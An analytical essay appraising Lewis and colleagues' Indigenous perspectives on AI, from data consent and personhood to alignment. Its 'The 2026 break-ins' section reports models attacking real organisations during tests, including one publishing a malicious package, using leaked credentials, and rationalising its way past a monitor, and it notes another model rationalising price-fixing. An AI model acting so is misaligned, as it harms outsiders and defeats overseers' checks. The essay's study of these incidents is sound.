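Some critics object to AI before considering what it is. Niigaan Sinclair, an Anishinaabe writer and columnist for the Winnipeg Free Press, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent (*AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, 2026). This objection applies to any author's work, but the loss may be greater when a text carries knowledge that belongs to a whole community.

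Lilly Brown, the Gumbaynngirr chief executive of the Aboriginal publisher Magabala Books, described such a case to the UN Special Rapporteur on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in *Verbal Submission*. She said the publisher learned in March 2025 that Meta had scraped more than 37 of its titles to train AI. They included *Yorro Yorro*, a book of great cultural significance, and a history of the Bunuba resistance. The creators had not consented or been paid, and Brown said that Australian copyright law gave them and their families no recourse.

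This is hard to reconcile with the giving away of possessions in the Lakota *huŋká* ceremony, Kite's model for making relatives. A company that trains AI on other people's stories starts by taking from them. This argument applies to particular companies and would not apply to a community that built a system from its own recordings, with its own permission. But most people use AI through large companies' products, so such systems are a small exception for now.

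Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who goes further and treats information itself as a living treasure with its own life force, genealogy and sacredness, which people should look after rather than own. In a workshop at an Indigenous technology summit, Craig compared AI firms' behaviour to the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed other peoples' lands. Her view of information is as thoroughly relational as anything in Making Kin, but it protects the knowledge that goes into a machine, and someone could hold it without believing they owe the machine anything.

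### Persons, tools and responsibility

Pope Leo XIV raised a different worry when he addressed AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he called machines "tools, not persons" and said that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". Anyone they harmed would then confront "a faceless entity". He was responding to proposals to give AI legal status, so his objection applies to Lewis's work only by extension.

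This objection applies to part of the work. Making Kin doesn't propose legal personhood for AI, but the position paper includes the rights of AI among the matters that Indigenous protocols should govern. A company could exploit such rights, for instance by claiming that its product had acted on its own. Yet kinship often makes people more responsible. Parents answer for a small child because the child is theirs, and a developer who took seriously Goulet's view of AI as a younger sibling would have to answer for how it was brought up. Pechawis shares some of the Pope's concern, because he fears powerful AIs with "even less public accountability" than their creators.

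Calling a machine a tool doesn't keep anyone accountable either. Carlson and Worrell point to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Responsibility became hard to trace without anyone having to think of Robodebt as a person. An official with a duty to check the debts and the power to cancel them would have helped the people it harmed, whatever anyone believed about the software.

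*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, contrasts Christopher Stone's 1972 argument for giving trees and rivers standing in court with more recent arguments about how the law should treat AI. Stone, a legal scholar, proposed standing as a way to change how people understood their relation to the environment, so his argument depends on what people value. The more recent scholars start from the fact that people deal with AI as if it had intentions, and infer that the law should treat it accordingly. That inference depends on a claim about machines.

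Making Kin contains both kinds of argument. Arista and Kite are closer to Stone because they want people to change their relations with one another and with the land. When Pechawis imagines self-aware machines, he is closer to the recent scholars.

The same essay quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nobody could treat a thing as both a tool and a colleague. The Hawaiians' relation to taro suggests that use and kinship, at least, can go together. The example also shows that a relative need not be a person in the Pope's sense, though software may have little in common with taro.

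### Companions for sale

Kin language might also suit companies that sell AI friends and partners. If customers already feel that a chatbot is a sister, telling them they owe it loyalty could keep them paying. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a relational account of AI's moral standing, cites Muldoon and Parke's phrase "cruel companionship" for such products, which promise intimacy but by design rule out real reciprocity. The same paper cites an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from conversations with AI companions, which identified six categories of harmful behaviour, including encouragement of self-harm.

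This is not a criticism of Lewis, whose co-authors' standards would count against most of these products. A companion whose owner charges a monthly fee and can change its personality overnight has little in common with a relative made through the huŋká ceremony. It also fails Arista's test if its purpose is to make its developers richer. But a company can use a word like "kin" without accepting the duties attached to it, as the tourist industry did with aloha. People who have no ceremony for making relatives would hear little more than that AI is family, which is a reason to be wary of kin language in advice meant for everyone.

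Kite's account is the hardest to misuse in this way, because she ties any relationship with AI to the mines that supplied its materials. A customer who took this seriously would want to know where the metal in the servers came from and who lives beside the data centre. The same reasoning could extend to the writers whose books trained the model, although Kite does not discuss them.

Indigenous delegates at the United Nations have called for free, prior and informed consent before anyone builds data centres on their lands, and some tribes in the United States have passed moratoriums. One very large data centre can draw as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the technology company Animikii's digest of a Grist report.

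People can demand consent for a data centre without believing that stones are ancestors, so the policy doesn't depend on Kite's cosmology. She adds that anyone who welcomes AI as kin has to consider the land too. She doesn't say what to do when obligations to different relatives conflict, though a tribe that bans data centres has put its land and water before any machine.

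## Does the work help with the risks of advanced AI and with technical alignment?

"Making Kin", the essay by Lewis and colleagues, discusses very powerful machines most fully in the part by Pechawis. He fears anonymous hyper-intelligences that would run social, economic and military strategy for governments and corporations. They would be dangerous because they would do what their owners wanted, following the values he blames for genocide against Indigenous peoples and for bringing the environment close to collapse. He says he isn't worried about rogue hyper-intelligences "going Skynet", a reference to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

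He adds that AIs would differ greatly from one another, and that programming languages and coding style would shape them along with the developers' values. The claim about programming languages doesn't fit modern language models well, because they get most of their behaviour from the text they train on and from feedback on their answers. A team that rewrote its software in a Cree-based programming language would still have to decide what text and whose feedback to use. Those decisions depend on the developers' values, so that part of his claim still holds.

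Lewis has been more hopeful. In *Break the Digital Monoculture*, a June 2021 Digital Earth interview, he said that if AI ever wakes up, he wants it to look around and think that people have treated it well. He thought people should stop expecting AI to hate them, and that it would help not to treat it as a servant. This may be wise, but it relies on a guess that an AI would respond to kindness roughly as a person might. It also leaves out the danger that a machine could harm people without hating them, because they were in the way of its task.

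### The dispute about intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Lewis and colleagues discuss it in their 2024 paper on Abundant Intelligences, mainly to criticise how its proponents define intelligence. In a footnote they warn that the subject is controversial and report, without giving their own verdict, that research communities usually treat the argument for AGI as "esoteric". That description is now out of date. Anthropic (2026), a leading AI company, supports coordinating the pace of frontier development so that safety research has time to keep up.

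The definition they criticise comes from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. It measures intelligence by how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also expressed this mathematically, as a weighted sum of the rewards the agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate. They weight each environment by 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

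Lewis and his co-authors like that this account makes intelligence depend on what happens between an agent and its surroundings, but they object that it still treats intelligence as the property of a single, self-contained agent. In their view, an agent enters a web of relations that already exists, and the social, cultural and material environment matters as much to intelligence as the agent does.

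The definition is somewhat less individualist than they suggest, since the agent could be a canoe crew or a company, and other people can be part of the environment. They could make a better argument from the weights it assigns to environments. Every extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the total, and a world as intricate as a fishing community would probably add almost nothing to it. The formula also takes the reward as given, without specifying who decided what to reward.

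Their second objection is that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which also claimed that racial groups cluster at different levels of IQ. Gottfredson had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. According to Lewis and his co-authors, 20 of the signatories, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main funder of studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior.

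This history is ugly, but it doesn't make Legg and Hutter's definition wrong. They quoted Gottfredson alongside other psychologists, and their formula contains no IQ test and no ranking of human groups. Lewis and his co-authors concede that Gottfredson's sentence defining intelligence looks fairly standard when read alone. The history is a good reason to check what a definition leaves out and who might gain from being ranked by it. Any fault found this way, such as the assumption of an isolated agent, would be a fault no matter who had written the definition.

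A better definition of intelligence would not make powerful systems safer either. If everyone agreed to call a system intelligent only when it acted with care for those around it, a system that broke into a hospital's computers without such care would no longer count as intelligent, but it would still be able to break in.

### The 2026 break-ins

Something similar has since happened, though not to a hospital. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had looked for such cases after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar one. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published an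 assessment of what had gone wrong.

Each test presented a model with a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret from a target machine. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, which gives some idea of what current systems can do.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, but registering one required a phone number. It tried unsuccessfully to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, then used a free email provider instead. With that address, it opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

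Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the evidence shown to the model and reran it from points in the record. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has also given the evaluator METR access for an independent investigation.

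The long unsupervised runs and the real victims support Pechawis's fear about the scale of the consequences. The victims had no say in the test and depended on the developer to search its own records and tell them, which supports his fear about accountability. The models had no separate goal, which counts against the Skynet story, at least in these cases. But Pechawis expected machines to carry out their owners' strategies faithfully, and Anthropic had not wanted its models to attack outsiders. Mythos 5 went further in pursuing its task than its developer intended, which was neither rebellion nor obedience. Preventing this kind of behavior is a large part of what alignment researchers try to do.

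### Choosing values and acting on them

Alignment involves at least two jobs: deciding which values an AI system should follow, and making the system follow them reliably, including in untested situations. Choosing good values does not guarantee that the system will follow them. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which rationalised fixing prices in a business test although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Teaching it better business ethics might not have helped, because it could already give the right answer.

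Lewis and his co-authors mostly address what AI should be for and who decides. Arista's standard of pono concerns the first question, and the position paper's guidelines largely concern the second. The 2024 paper comes closest to technical alignment in its plans for systems of several interacting agents. The team wants humans to guide the agents' training so that human needs and values enter into their objectives. It also plans agents with consensus-based goals that learn by watching how others behave. An alignment researcher would recognise these ideas, but they take up only a few sentences in a research plan, with no method for checking whether the agents learned the right thing.

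### Soil health in six phases

The programme's Hawaiian soil-health project, which grew from Arista's idea of treating AI as ʻĀIna, is a good case for seeing what its method could contribute. The team wants to combine soil science with *aloha ʻāina*, reverence for a living landscape, and *ʻāina momona*, the intentional cultivation of abundance. They object that existing AI tools for farming focus on extracting as much as possible from the land. Imagine a farmer who wants to know whether to replant a taro field this season. The six phases might then go as follows:

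- Understand: the team listens to farmers and knowledge holders, and learns that the field's history and the stream that feeds it matter as well as the soil.
- Imagine: farmers, artists and engineers picture a tool together, perhaps one that asks about the stream before it gives any advice.
- Formalize: the team turns what it has learned into something a computer can process.
- Develop: engineers build datasets, models and algorithms from that material.
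- Implement: knowledge holders try out prototypes, and the engineers revise them.
- Integrate: the tool becomes part of how the community farms.

Some of the third phase is easy because acidity and carbon content are already numbers, and machine learning can make them cheaper to obtain. *Mid‐infrared spectroscopy and machine learning improve accessibility of Hawaiʻi soil health assessment* describes an alternative to costly laboratory methods, although nothing shows that it came from Abundant Intelligences. Reverence is much harder to quantify. The team could count the ceremonies held at a field, for example, but then a farmer could hold ceremonies just to raise the score. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes the general point that once a measure becomes a target, it drifts away from the value it stood for.

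A fixed rule, such as resting the field after three harvests, would be harder to game, but a knowledge holder might want to break it in a year when families needed food. The team could instead give a language model the relevant chants to interpret, if the people who keep the chants agreed. Or the team could leave reverence out of the software and have the tool show the farmer whom to ask. This last option might preserve the most knowledge, but it would change the AI very little.

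*IKTRACE*, software for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, uses a graph that links documents to concepts through "is a" relations. These links record what kind of knowledge a document contains. Recording who may pass that knowledge on, or what a listener owes in return, would need much more structure.

A project can also formalize Indigenous knowledge successfully in technical terms and still fail the test set by Lewis and his co-authors. They warn about researchers who extract traditional knowledge in ways that harm communities, and cite a 2022 paper that took Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language, as the inspiration for a language to guide swarms of machines. In the 2021 interview, Lewis asked how to make Indigenous epistemologies computable without doing "violence" to them. He and his co-authors do not yet have an answer in the 2024 paper, and they admit that the gaps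 between knowledge systems may be too wide to bridge. They think the experiment is still worth doing because it would reveal where the limits are.

A general-purpose model with a billion users would make almost every phase harder. The team would have no single community to listen to and couldn't fit everyone affected into a workshop. It would have to represent thousands of frameworks, some of which conflict, and settling those conflicts would require the kind of general principle that Lewis and his co-authors distrust. Knowledge holders could review a few hundred answers about taro, but not the model's answers to everyone else.

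It would be more practical to build the soil tool on top of a general model and let the community control what it adds, much as Keegan proposed for Māori. But the tool would then inherit the general model's faults. If it could open irrigation gates, and the underlying model tended to finish tasks recklessly, it might flood the farmer's field despite everyone's careful work on aloha ʻāina. The Pods therefore have their own reasons to want the reliability problem solved.

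There is little evidence so far of how formalizing works in practice. The soil project does not appear to have published any results by late 2026, and the programme won't focus on technical problems until 2027. Lewis says in The Eastern Door's *Making space for Indigenous AI* that the team spent most of a year on "plumbing", such as hiring staff and writing policies. When the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa announced the grant in *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge*, it released footage of two storytelling projects, one of which visualises the opening lines of the Kumulipo, the Hawaiian creation chant. Given that timing, the projects probably predate the programme.

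A separate course at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has produced more prototypes. Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) describes the seven-week course, where First Nations, Inuit and Métis participants presented their prototypes on 16 July 2026. One is an assistant that gives personalised advice on oral health, according to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026). BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports that Abundant Intelligences has co-organised an Indigenous AI gathering with Mila, but the prototypes are the participants' own. They suggest that training people may produce results sooner than redesigning AI. Lewis and his co-authors expected something similar, saying that even if their programme falls short, it will leave behind more Indigenous people with technical training and a network of researchers and communities.

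### The values inside technical work

Lewis and his co-authors could reply that choosing values can't be separated so neatly from making systems reliable, because technical methods already contain values and assumptions about what a person is. In *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, Lewis blames AI's persistent bias on frameworks that treat the knower as a selfish individual.

There is good evidence for part of this reply. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes experiments that varied who rated a model's answers, what scale they used and how the researchers combined conflicting ratings. These choices changed how the trained models behaved. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the related criticism that training on human feedback mostly aims at average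 preferences and so obscures legitimate differences between groups. It adds that engineers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement.

Even the break-ins were partly a social problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Protocols exist to settle who may enter a place and who can give permission. A designer who took the position paper seriously might have trained the model to ask before entering.

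That would have helped less with Mythos 5, which produced reasons to continue. Its reasoning was persuasive enough that one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, when tested on the record of the incident, accepted that the environment was simulated and missed the incident. Engineers need ways to tell when a model's stated reasons are unreliable, even if they accept everything Lewis says about the values inside technical work. Making Kin, the position paper and the plans for Abundant Intelligences do not offer any.

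Researchers who want AI to serve many sets of values have developed their own methods. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines pluralistic alignment as the capacity to represent and navigate conflicting value systems within a single AI framework. One method has several language models work together. Another uses a few examples to adapt a model to a group's preferences, which avoids maintaining a separate model for each group.

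This is an appealing answer to the problem of a billion users, but a company could adapt its model to Hawaiian preferences from a handful of examples without asking any Hawaiians, and would keep control of the result. Lewis and Abundant Intelligences want communities to make those decisions themselves.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a difficulty for both approaches by arguing that a procedure among people with harmful values may simply endorse those values. It therefore proposes a floor of requirements that no system may violate, with broad room for different values above it. The position paper's standard of doing no harm could be part of that floor, but its guideline on governance from protocol doesn't cover cases where a community's protocol permits something harmful to outsiders. A ban on breaking into strangers' computers would be an easy first limit to set.

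The closest match to Lewis's ideas is probably "thick alignment", a phrase that Schmer-Galunder takes from Alondra Nelson. It builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink. A thin description records that an eyelid moved, while a thick one explains whether the person was winking, twitching or making fun of somebody else's wink. Schmer-Galunder thinks most alignment work is thin because it infers values from behaviour and turns them into numbers to optimise. She wants affected communities to have authority over what their values mean, and she wants designers to treat persons as formed by their relationships. (Her criticism would also apply to the Abundant Intelligences plan for agents that learn by watching others, unless somebody explained to them what they were seeing.)

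All this sounds much like Lewis, and Schmer-Galunder discusses Indigenous futurism and the Haudenosaunee principle of considering seven generations, but she doesn't cite him. *Alignment Is Not Enough* doesn't cite him either. It bases obligations towards AI on relationships and counts data centres and energy grids as part of an AI's body, an idea close to Kite's, but it reaches that position through posthumanist philosophy, feminist ethics and novels. *ArGen* (2025), which describes a way of training models against policies written as code, takes its main account of Indigenous epistemologies from Ofosu-Asare rather than Lewis. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites another related work, Varshney's "Decolonial AI alignment".

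*The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* (2025) quotes the position paper's warning that a purely Western, utilitarian view could lead people into a master-slave relationship with AI, and uses it to argue for small AI systems that strengthen communities. *The Right to AI* lists both the position paper and technical work on alignment in its bibliography. These papers bring Lewis's work closer to alignment research, but they are mainly about who should build and control AI, and neither applies his work to the reliability problem.

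No frontier safety researcher appears to have answered Lewis or his co-authors in print, so Lewis and his co-authors haven't had to respond to the objection about reliability. The planned agents with consensus-based goals would give the two groups something to discuss. Researchers could test these agents the way Anthropic tested its models after the break-ins, with a task that a model can complete only by going outside the systems it is allowed to use. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.
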